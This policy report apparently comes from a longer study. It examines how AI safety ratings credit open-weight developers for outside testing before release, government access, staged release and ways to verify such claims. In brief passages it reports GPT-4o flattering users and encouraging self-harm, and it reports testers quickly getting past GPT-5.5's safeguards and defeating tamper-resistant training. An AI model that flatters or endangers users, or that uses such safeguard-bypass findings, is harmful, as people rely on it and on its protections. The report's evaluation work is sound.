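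Publishing the testers' terms would take Thinking Machines very little effort. A few lines for each organisation would be enough to state the dates of access, the versions it received, whether it could fine-tune them, and who had the final say over publication.

### Whether testing can wait until the weights are public

Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can evaluate it and examine its weights for as long as they like, without a contract or the developer's approval. Thousands of people can look for problems instead of four organisations. Much of what researchers know about the weakness of refusals comes from studies of published weights. Testing after release is better by every standard in this section except timing, so someone could object that the effort of arranging evaluation before release is unnecessary.

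If outside evaluators first test an open-weight model after its release, their findings come too late to change the release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluation found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss, because users had their own copies of the weights. When Casper and colleagues wrote, users were downloading the larger version more than three million times a month.

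The objection is stronger for models that are plainly weaker than what people can already download. Testing such a model for a month would take up scarce experts' time and delay the model's benefits, and withholding it over a bad finding would prevent little harm. The developer still needs some evidence that the model is weaker, including after fine-tuning, but its own tests and a short outside check may be enough.

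A model that might add a new danger is best tested both before and after release. A few evaluators with deep access can first look for reasons to stop the release. If the developer publishes their methods and results in enough detail, outsiders can later repeat the tests on the public weights and find out whether the evaluators missed something. Those findings matter most for the next model, because the developer can still withhold its weights.

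## Can open-weight developers get government testing before release?

Most open-weight developers have no clear route to government testing before release. The American and British institutes test unreleased models mainly for a few large companies, under voluntary arrangements. The review process the White House completed in August 2026 reportedly covers only closed models. Kimi K3 is the clearest public case of either institute testing an open-weight model before its weights were released, but any customer could already use the model by then.

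### Who has an arrangement

CAISI started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, but its core work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It tests leading models for risks involving hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

Developers give CAISI their unreleased models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Officials renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The newer agreements let CAISI test models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will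 evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

Testing under the early agreements led OpenAI and Anthropic to make concrete security improvements, according to NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI ran the tests with UK AISI.

UK AISI also depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release, and that cooperation can be partial. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI let the institute test GPT-5.5, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI said its own checks showed that the final safeguards worked. A rater who sees that UK AISI tested a model therefore still has to check which version it tested.

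A company that has an agreement may not use it for every model. OpenAI had been working with CAISI for about a year when it published gpt-oss in August 2025, yet it named no government body among its outside reviewers. CAISI may have seen the model privately, but a rater can't credit an undisclosed test. xAI published Grok-2's weights nine months before it signed with CAISI. Thinking Machines used four private organisations for Inkling.

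UK AISI usually seems to wait for an open-weight model's weights to be released before testing it. It said it planned to do this for Kimi K3, though it then tested the hosted version instead, and it published its assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro more than a month after the weights came out. Once the weights are public, the institute can download them without anyone's permission. An open-weight developer may therefore get a thorough government test without asking for one, but too late for the result to affect the release.

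In September 2026, the US government asked developers to show new models to US agencies before UK AISI. If developers comply, UK AISI may have less time for testing, and it has sometimes had only a few days with a closed model. The request could be especially difficult for an American open-weight developer, which might have to wait for a US review that doesn't accept its model before giving UK AISI access.

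### A framework for closed models

President Trump ordered a voluntary review process for advanced models in June 2026. Officials completed it on August 1 and briefed selected companies three days later. They did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefing or heard about it.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on access for the company's own employees. The tests of hacking ability are classified.

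Thirty days is about the same as the 20 business days in the EU's code, so an open-weight developer could benefit a good deal from the process if it were allowed to take part.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. A day after the briefing, *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering adding open-weight models later.

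*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) found that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model for testing or what would follow if they did. A developer might argue that an unreleased model qualifies, since every open-weight model is closed until its developer publishes it. According to Axios, the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. That protects developers from later interference, but it doesn't give them a way to request a test beforehand.

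There is a case for the exemption. The framework is meant for the most capable models, and in August the best American closed models were still ahead of any model people could download. Nolan also reports the view that companies trying to catch up would benefit from fewer regulatory obstacles. The administration wants American open models to spread, too. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that they should become a leading choice around the world, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

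But the capability argument has weakened since August. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well in UK AISI's hacking tests as a closed model from June. The exemption also removes the check from the only kind of release a government can't reverse. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationalities in real time and switched off both models worldwide. Nobody could have switched off downloaded copies. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticised the exemption because open-weight models arguably pose the greatest risks.

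The secrecy creates a separate problem for smaller developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials generally left them and open-source companies out of the preview. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest companies. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported concern that companies would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. As of September 10, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News.

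Large open-weight developers are in a better position than small ones. Nvidia's staff took part in the August meetings, where participants discussed open-source models, as *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported. In September, Nvidia and Meta also joined a White House commitment that included independent audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies, including these two, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Hiring an auditor may be useful, but it doesn't ensure that the government will test a particular model before its weights are released.

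### What Congress might change

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would replace the voluntary process. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Who would test | What would happen before release |
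|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs a licence |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |

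Hashim and colleagues don't distinguish open-weight models from closed ones in their comparison. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need an annual independent audit. Under such a rule, a large open-weight developer would have the same duties as a closed one, while a small developer below the computing threshold would have none.

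For open weights, the most important part of these bills is when the government can block a model. It must act before the weights are public, so the regulator needs to know about the planned release and have enough time to test. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be well placed to do this because they would test models before a company used them, even internally.

None of this helps a rater who is grading releases now. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Congress may not pass any of the bills. An American regulator would also have trouble placing evaluators inside a company in Beijing.

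### What Chinese developers face

Chinese developers' legal duties at home mostly concern services, not weights. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people. The measures exempt organisations that develop models without offering a service to the public there, so uploading weights to a foreign website does not by itself trigger the assessment.

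Companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek run public chatbots in China, so they have to comply. But the assessments focus on what a service tells its users, including forbidden political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A chatbot could pass them and still be based on a model that someone could retrain for hacking.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, also tests models. A rater could count a CAICT test if the developer showed that it covered dangerous capabilities and ended before the weights were public. A certificate that the model's content is acceptable would not be enough. In December, DeepSeek promised to test every open-weight candidate without its server safeguards. That is closer to what a rater needs, but it is company policy and DeepSeek does the testing itself.

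Foreign governments have mostly tested Chinese models late. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 essay in Just Security, calls American testing of them "slow and sporadic". CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. UK AISI's publications covered only American systems until 2026, and its first standalone assessment of a Chinese model was of Kimi K3.

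The essay's author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then "languished" inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. This is the account of one former official, who says they saw it happen. The test came too late to affect the release, but publishing the results promptly could have warned people who were downloading the model.

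Just Security is less convincing when it says that Chinese developers neither test rigorously nor publish extensive documentation. Moonshot has since published its comparison of two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which few American developers have matched. The essay is right, though, that the institutes could have tested Chinese models much sooner, as they showed with Kimi K3.

The American framework won't fix this. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the US government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

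### Whether a missing test should cost points

A rating that gives points for government testing will favour companies that governments choose to test. One objection is that developers shouldn't lose points for lacking tests they couldn't get. A start-up that officials didn't select may be as careful as Google, and marking it down would treat the government's choice of partners as a judgment about safety. Nolan found that some open-weight companies already feared losing customers to "government-approved" closed models, and a rating could make that worse.

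The favoured companies' participation is also weaker evidence of good intentions than it appears. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. After the order that led Anthropic to switch off two models, a closed developer has strong commercial reasons to cooperate. Giving full credit for government access would partly reward companies for giving in to pressure that open-weight developers don't face.

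However, people use ratings to judge how dangerous a company's models are, and a model has gone untested whether its developer refused a test or never had the chance to get one. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argues for testing even open-weight models that are probably harmless, because eventually one will be harmful. Its example is Stable Diffusion 1.5. People discovered only after its release that it could generate child sexual abuse material, and copies kept circulating after the official version was gone.

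Both sides have a point, partly because one is grading how well the developer behaved and the other is grading how much anyone knows about the model. A single score for "government testing" mixes the two, and how a rater handles a missing test can change the ranking.

Suppose a rating has 100 points, with 10 for government testing, and two developers each earn 60 of the other 90. The first has an agreement with CAISI and earns 8 points for its test, which brings its total to 68. The second could not get a test. If the rater gives the second developer zero for the item, its total is 60. If the rater leaves out the item and scales up the rest, its score is 60/90, or about 67 out of 100.

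Leaving out the item can reward a company for avoiding the institutes, even though this method looks fairer. If the first developer had earned only 5 points for its test, it would have ended with 65 and fallen behind a developer that no government had tested. A company with average marks would then do better by claiming that it had no access. So the rater should leave out the item only for a developer that can show it tried to get access.

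### What a documented offer should contain

An offer of testing is easy to write, so it should be specific. The developer should name the institute, make the offer early enough for about 20 business days of testing before the planned release, and say which version the testers would get and whether they could fine-tune it. The developer should also let the institute publish its conclusions, and should show the rater the institute's reply or, if there was none, the dates of the developer's messages.

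A developer that expects a refusal risks nothing by making a generous offer. A rater can best guard against this by checking whether the developer gave the same terms to an evaluator that was able to accept. If a developer offers CAISI the helpful-only version of its model for a month but gives a private evaluator three days with the ordinary chatbot, the rater should give the offer to CAISI little weight.

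Even a sincere offer provides no information about the model. A rater can credit the developer for trying and still record that no government tested the model.

It would be unreasonable to expect every developer to approach every institute. One author argues in Just Security that the United States should test Chinese models, partly to provide evidence for restricting them, and separately that it should "go on offense against China's AI developers". The essay also reports that the Treasury secretary had threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that train on American models' outputs without permission. If Moonshot, which a White House official has accused of doing this, submitted a model for US testing, it would be giving evidence to a government that might use it against the company. Offering a model to UK AISI is less obviously risky, although the institute published its Kimi K3 results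 jointly with CAISI. A Chinese developer could reasonably choose a private evaluator instead.

### Whether a private evaluator is an equal substitute

A competent private team can do much of the work of government testing, including fine-tuning a model, running hacking tests and looking for sabotage. It may get more time than a government institute usually has, and it can work for small developers that no government has invited to testing. SecureBio tested a retrained version of gpt-oss directly. That is deeper access than the two institutes reported having to Kimi K3.

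Government testers have a few advantages over private evaluators. They can use classified information about weapons or what hostile groups are trying to do, and they can warn the people who run power grids or hospitals. Developers also don't usually pay government institutes, while a private evaluator may depend on the developer for its next contract. These advantages matter most for models that come closest to a serious weapons risk. For those models, a rater should treat private testing as good but incomplete evidence, and ask whether the evaluator had specialists in the relevant weapons.

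Government testing has weaknesses as public evidence. If CAISI tests a model in a classified environment, the developer may be unable to disclose the findings, and the rater may learn only that a test took place, not whether the results were dangerous or reassuring. A private evaluator that can publish its methods and conclusions gives the rater more to assess. It is sensible to keep the details of a weapons test secret, but an institute could still confirm the dates, the version it tested and the risks it covered.

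Political pressure can also affect what an institute tests and publishes, as with the delay to the DeepSeek-R1 results. In 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, had to leave as CAISI's director after four days, Tom's Hardware reported. Neither case shows that CAISI has changed a finding. But an institute that answers to ministers may time its publications to suit them, and its reports on foreign models may cover matters other than danger. CAISI, for example, also measures how closely Chinese models follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. That may be useful to know, but a rater deciding on credit for pre-release safety testing should not count it.

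Private evaluators face commercial pressure instead, so neither kind of tester deserves automatic trust. A rater can hold both to the same requirements on access, time and publication. A private test of a model's hacking ability that meets them should earn as much credit as a government test of the same ability. A short government test of a chatbot with its safeguards on should earn less.

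## How do existing safety ratings treat these steps?

Existing safety ratings give some credit for outside testing before release and very little for staged release. The most detailed rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026), has an indicator for outside testing but none for publishing weights in stages. It grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It does not grade Moonshot or Thinking Machines.

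The Institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as Risk Assessment, Current Harms and Safety Frameworks. They used public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered, and largely had to trust what companies said. A panel of seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each expert gave a company one letter grade for a whole domain, with no fixed weights for the indicators within it. The Institute averaged the experts' grades to get each domain score, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

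The grades are based on evidence up to June 3, 2026, so they can't reflect Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek's December policy on releasing weights. A fifth edition may be close, since this was the fourth and the third came out in December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### What the Index counts as outside testing

The Future of Life Institute includes "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing" among the six indicators in its Risk Assessment domain, which covers what companies did with their current flagship models rather than what they promised. The indicator covers whether companies "enable external safety assessments of frontier AI models before public release" and how independent the testers are. The institute looks at four kinds of independence: institutional affiliation (whether the tester has ties to the developer), methodological autonomy (who chooses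 the tests), access autonomy (how freely the tester can use the model) and publication freedom.

| Company and model | Public weights? | Outside testing before release | Risk Assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | No | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI and others; up to three weeks; helpful-only version | C+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | No | UK AISI, on hacking and misalignment | C+ |
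| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis; up to three weeks; safety filters off | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | No | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio; helpful-only version | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No | Not specified | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No public mention | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Yes | No public mention | F |
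| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Yes | None commissioned | F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Yes | No public mention | F |

Only three of the nine flagships have public weights, and the Index records no outside testing before release for any of the three. The entries for DeepSeek and Mistral say "No public mention", so either company may have arranged a test privately. Z.ai's entry is more certain because the company told the Institute that it had commissioned no such test for GLM-5. Its survey answers a year earlier, however, had described generous terms for outside evaluators.

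The entries for the closed models also have gaps. Google pays its testers, summarises their findings itself and has the final say over what it publishes. Meta did not say whether its testers had financial ties to the company or could publish freely. One or more reviewers thought payment by the developer limited testers' independence, even though OpenAI and Google say that payment never depends on the result.

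The indicator is a poor fit for open-weight releases partly because it covers only flagship models. OpenAI's entry is about GPT-5.5, so the company gets no credit in this edition for letting SecureBio test a retrained version of gpt-oss. A neighbouring indicator covers whether outside experts reviewed a company's own safety tests. METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang did this for gpt-oss, but OpenAI's entry is "Not Mentioned", as are those of the other eight companies. The flagship-only rule also affects Alibaba, which publishes the weights of smaller Qwen models but is graded on one that it keeps closed.

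The second is the phrase "before public release", which is clear enough for a closed model but ambiguous when a hosted preview comes before the weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 after the public could use it but before anyone could download it. Read literally, the definition would exclude that test, even though the results came out while Moonshot could still withhold the weights.

### Where the Index touches on staged release

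The "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning" indicator, under Current Harms, covers publishing weights most directly. The grading sheet records "Frontier model weights protected" for companies whose flagship models are closed. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, it records that they fully released the weights with no tamper-resistant safeguards. A developer that spent two months testing before release would get the same entry as one that published on the first day. Open-weight developers would probably also struggle to do well on this indicator, since UK AISI found even tamper-resistant training easy to defeat.

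Public weights count as an advantage under another indicator in the same domain, on user privacy, because people can run the model on their own machines without sending data to the developer. Publishing weights can therefore both hurt and help a company's rating in that domain, and each reviewer decides which effect matters more.

Staged access appears only in descriptions of companies' policies. Meta's safety framework distinguishes limited, controlled, closed and open release, and lists early access for defenders as one way to reduce hacking risks. Meta also expects safeguards on an open-weight model to withstand further training. Reviewers could reward Meta for these passages under Safety Frameworks, where it received a C-, but were not required to. The Institute also did not track past releases closely. Its sheet on fine-tuning lists Grok-1 as xAI's open-weight model and leaves out the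 more recent Grok-2.

### How many points is outside testing worth?

Nobody outside the panel can say how much these steps affect a company's grade. Suppose every reviewer gives outside testing the same share, w, of the Risk Assessment grade. If a company goes from no testing (worth 0) to excellent testing (worth 4) and nothing else changes, its Risk Assessment score rises by 4w. Its overall score rises by 4w/6, because Risk Assessment is one of six domains.

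If the six indicators count equally, w is 1/6 and the gain is 0.11 points, which would raise DeepSeek's score from 0.47 to 0.58, still a failing grade. If reviewers think outside testing matters as much as the other five indicators combined, w is 1/2 and the gain is 0.33, which would raise the score to 0.80, a D-. Whether the testing would lift DeepSeek out of a failing grade therefore depends on a weight that the reviewers don't disclose.

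This calculation simplifies the real process, because reviewers don't have to add up indicators. They receive a written description of each grade. In Risk Assessment, a C goes with "little external input" and a D with "no external review", but each description also covers the quality of the company's own tests and how well it controls serious harms. The scale doesn't specify which grade to give a company with excellent internal tests but no external review.

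The published grades don't reveal how much each factor counts either. Anthropic's entry names one outside tester and Meta's names eight, yet Anthropic received a C+ and Meta a D+. The Institute attributes OpenAI's lead in this domain partly to its varied outside testing, but OpenAI received the same letter grade as Anthropic and Google. Other strengths and weaknesses could explain these results. The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't use them to infer the weighting.

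There is a good argument for discretion because an expert can tell a thorough outside test from a superficial one, while both would get the same score on a yes-or-no item. The Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose the weights and keeping the grades consistent. But discretion has a serious drawback for a developer deciding whether to delay a release by four weeks, because the developer can't find out how much credit the delay would earn.

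### Other ratings

SaferAI, a risk management non-profit, rates companies' published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which uses SaferAI's structure for its own Safety Frameworks domain, says SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The closest item to staged release in that structure is "containment (controlling access to AI models)", one of three kinds of risk treatment.

A rating of published frameworks mainly rewards developers for what they promise to do. It can credit a developer for writing down a stop condition before seeing the results, which is valuable and easy for outsiders to read, but it can't show whether the developer followed it. A company without a framework, such as Z.ai when the Index appeared, would also get no credit for a careful delay.

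AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, is closer to a rating of conduct, since it evaluates what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI Lab Watch was last updated on September 15, 2025, so its ratings might take gpt-oss into account, but not Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or any other release from 2026. A companion site, AI Safety Claims, was last updated two weeks earlier.

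Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition dates from December 2025, rewards disclosure. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the index's yes-or-no indicators to 41 language models or groups of models. It used indicators about training and left out those on deployment and governance, so its scores are not evidence about release practice. Its method does show what a disclosure score means. A model gets 1 if its documents meet the requirement and 0 if they don't, so a developer can get a 0 for something it did but did not adequately document.

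Scoring of this kind would credit a developer that fully described a rushed release, but not one that tested carefully and kept the details private. That makes sense for a transparency rating, but a rater who used the score in a safety grade would be treating openness about a process as proof that the process was good.

Islam and Zaman's scoring makes each indicator worth one point out of 24, so the value of each item is clear, but the totals can still mislead. The open models OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, although OLMo 3 had gained three indicators and lost three others. Across 24 comparisons between consecutive releases, scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over several releases. If documentation of outside testing is as unstable as documentation of training, a rater needs to check it for every release instead of carrying over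 last year's answer.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on a newer tracker, which appeared in December 2026. It found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models faring worst. The comparison covers model behaviour rather than release practice, so two identical models would get the same result even if one developer had published its weights at once and the other had first given testers a month with the model. Staged release would affect the result only if the developer had used the time to change the model.

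### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last in the Index, told Axios that the Institute's approach penalises open-source efforts (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). The company argued that businesses using its models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them, and can add the safety controls they need. It also said that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, and that open models are the check on that power because outsiders can examine them.

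The objection is partly right. The fine-tuning indicator counts against any company that publishes its weights, whatever the company did first. The Index covers some outside testing after release through its indicator on bug bounties, programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. But that indicator credits a developer only for running such a programme, not for letting anyone examine its weights, which is one of the main benefits of openness. Axios notes that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Because reviewers have discretion over how to weight the indicators, outsiders can't rule out that some marked open models down more than the evidence required.

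But openness explains little of Mistral's result. Publishing weights counts most directly against a company in the Current Harms domain, where Mistral received an F. A B-, the best grade any company received in that domain, would have raised Mistral's overall score by at most half a point, to no more than 0.83. Mistral would have passed xAI and DeepSeek but remained behind Alibaba (0.87) and Z.ai (0.88).

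Even that adjustment is generous, because much of the domain measures how the model behaves as its developer ships it. On AIR-Bench, a Stanford test of whether models refuse requests that break regulations or company policies, Mistral's model scored 0.40. Z.ai, which also publishes its flagship's weights, scored 0.94, the highest of the eight companies with results. Z.ai received a C- for Current Harms, above the D- for Meta, whose flagship was closed. In Risk Assessment, Alibaba, whose flagship was also closed, received the same F as the three companies with open flagships. Nine companies are too few to prove that the panel treated openness fairly, but closed developers that showed little safety work also received low grades.

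Mistral's point about customers' own controls is true of customers who want to use the model safely, such as a bank that can add filters and restrict what the model does. But someone who downloads the weights to attack a bank will not add those controls. Mistral therefore has a reason to find out what the model can do before publishing it, and no customer can do that on its behalf.

It therefore helps to separate what a developer gives up by publishing weights from what it could still have done beforehand:

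| Practice covered by the Index | Can an open-weight developer do it? |
|---|---|
| Stop users from training away the safeguards | Not reliably with current methods |
| Withdraw or restrict a faulty model after an incident | Not for copies that people have downloaded |
| Watermark the model's output | Partly, since users who run their own copy may be able to remove the mark |
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Yes |
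| Give outside testers early access | Yes |
| Pay people who find ways around the safeguards | Yes, though a fix reaches only people who install a new version |
| Publish a safety framework with stop conditions | Yes |
| Publish a whistleblowing policy | Yes |

Mistral could have carried out most of the practices that the Index recorded as missing and still published its model weights. It had published no safety framework of its own, there was no public mention of dangerous-capability tests or outside testing for Large 3, and it didn't answer the survey.

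The Institute advised Mistral to publish a full safety framework, engage seriously with existential safety and improve its weak benchmark results. All of this is compatible with open weights. But the Institute's recommendations for Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai don't include outside testing before release or publishing weights in stages. A company could follow all of the Institute's advice and still publish its next model without prior outside testing, unless its new framework required it.

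## How can a rater check that the steps happened?

The AI Safety Index depends heavily on what companies publish or write in a survey. In the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also has trouble distinguishing a company that handles risk badly from one that discloses little.

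A rater can check more about an open-weight release than about a closed one. Anyone can download the files, find out roughly when they appeared, and compare them with the files a tester examined.

### Z.ai's two answers

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey asked companies whether they had commissioned independent organisations to test their most capable model for dangerous capabilities before release. Z.ai answered yes. It named CAICT, the research body under China's industry ministry, and gave the scope as "General Safety Issues". In 2026, Z.ai answered no to the same question.

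The simplest explanation is that CAICT tested GLM-4.6, the model in the 2025 survey, and Z.ai commissioned no such test for the newer GLM-5. Both answers would then be true. They would conflict if Z.ai's 2026 answer was about GLM-4.6. The 2026 survey still lists that model, but the list is probably left over from the previous edition. It also names GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although OpenAI and Anthropic answered about GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

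A change to the survey could also have affected the answer. The yes-or-no question kept its wording, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute added a follow-up question about each tester's financial, governance and commercial ties to the company. Someone who saw that question might have read "independent" more strictly and decided that CAICT didn't qualify. The 2025 answer may also have been too generous, because the question asked about the dangerous capabilities a company had prioritised, and a test of general safety issues might not have covered them. Different people may also have filled in the two surveys, since Z.ai listed three safety teams in 2025 and a single Safety Center in 2026.

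None of this shows that Z.ai lied. A rater could resolve most of the doubt by asking both Z.ai and CAICT which version CAICT tested, when, and for what. Until they reply, the rater should record the 2025 test as unconfirmed. The rater should accept the 2026 answer, because a company has little reason to invent an answer that can only lower its grade.

### Ranking the evidence

For claims about outside testing, evidence becomes stronger as it depends less on the developer's word:

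| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The company states that outsiders tested the model but names nobody | Nobody can contact the testers, so almost any part of the claim could be false |
| The company names the testers, the dates and the version | The testers may remember it differently, or may not have finished |
| A named tester confirms these details | The tester may have had a different version from the published one |
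| The tester publishes its own report, and its record of the files matches the published weights | The developer may have paid the tester or removed findings from the report |
| An independent auditor checks the account against contracts, access logs and unredacted results | The audit may not cover the claim the rater cares about |

xAI's 2025 survey answers belong in the first row. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI reported that outsiders had tested Grok-4 for more than five weeks, using a helpful-only or base version. No other company reported a longer period. But xAI didn't name the testers, so a rater had nobody to ask.

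A list of testers helps only if the rater also checks what each one did. In its 2026 answer, OpenAI lists METR among the organisations it worked with, then says that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, partly for lack of capacity. A rater who assumed that every listed organisation had tested the model would have counted one test too many. Another company might not have volunteered this detail.

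### Checking the dates

The date weights became available is usually easy to find, but a rater shouldn't rely on the repository alone. Sites such as Hugging Face keep a history of uploads, which may show a date earlier than the public release if the developer uploaded the files to a private repository and made it public weeks later. The date can also look too late if the developer rewrote the history or moved the model to a new repository.

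Archived pages are a good second source because a developer can't edit a copy held by the Internet Archive. The Future of Life Institute links to a copy, saved on April 11, 2026, of a public leaderboard that helped it choose companies, because the leaderboard keeps changing. A rater should save the launch post, the download page and the access terms on the day of the announcement. For example, a saved copy of Kimi K3's download page would show that Moonshot had planned to publish on July 27 before the two institutes reported their findings.

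For a hosted preview, the service's changelog usually gives the first day of access, and customers' posts from that day can confirm it. Two records that the developer doesn't control are normally enough. A rater needs the time of day only when a test result and the weights came out on the same day.

Dates can prove that a delay happened but not why it happened, because a developer that waited for a safety test and one that waited for more computing capacity could leave identical upload histories.

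### Checking a gate

A rater can check a gated download by reading the access terms and then applying. This test is most useful when the applicant doesn't meet the stated criteria and applies truthfully, giving their real name and purpose. If the site grants access within minutes, probably nobody vetted the request. If the model might be dangerous, the rater should record the approval and not download the files.

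Refusals are weaker evidence. If a gate wrongly admits one in ten unqualified applicants, a rater who submits five unqualified test applications has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing all five refused and missing the problem. The developer's own figures for approvals and refusals are therefore also useful.

The rater should also look for leaks on file-sharing networks, forums and other hosting sites. People often rename leaked models, but an exact copy has the same digital fingerprint as the original. Finding no copies doesn't prove that nobody leaked the weights, because people can share them privately. If there was a leak, the rater needs its date, because the gate stopped restricting access on that day.

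### Asking both sides about a test

To check outside testing, a rater should separately ask the developer and the tester the same questions. When did access begin and end? Which version did the tester have, and could the tester retrain it? Did the developer remove anything from the findings?

Exact dates are much more useful than ranges. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22. Anyone can count the days from then to the release. Charnock and colleagues found that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week. Companies answering the survey report only the longest time that any tester had access, choosing from options such as "more than two weeks". A company that gave one tester three weeks and five others three days would give the same answer as one that gave all six three weeks. Companies also report the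 deepest access that any tester had, which may have gone to a different tester from the one with the most time.

Companies sometimes name their testers when asked. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't identify them, but Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis in its survey answer.

The version is harder to confirm for a closed model. Google told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and release, and that the summary in its model card didn't mention them. This answer also appears in OpenAI's column, apparently through a clerical error, and a rater who missed its references to Gemini would attribute Google's changes to OpenAI.

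Even a small change can matter. According to Transformer, UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards, and it couldn't properly check OpenAI's fix in the final configuration. Outsiders can inspect the files of an open-weight model to settle such a question, but they can't do this with a closed model.

### Matching the tested files to the published ones

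A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one letter in the file produces a completely different one. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. There are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

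An evaluator who has the model files can use this to record exactly what it tested:

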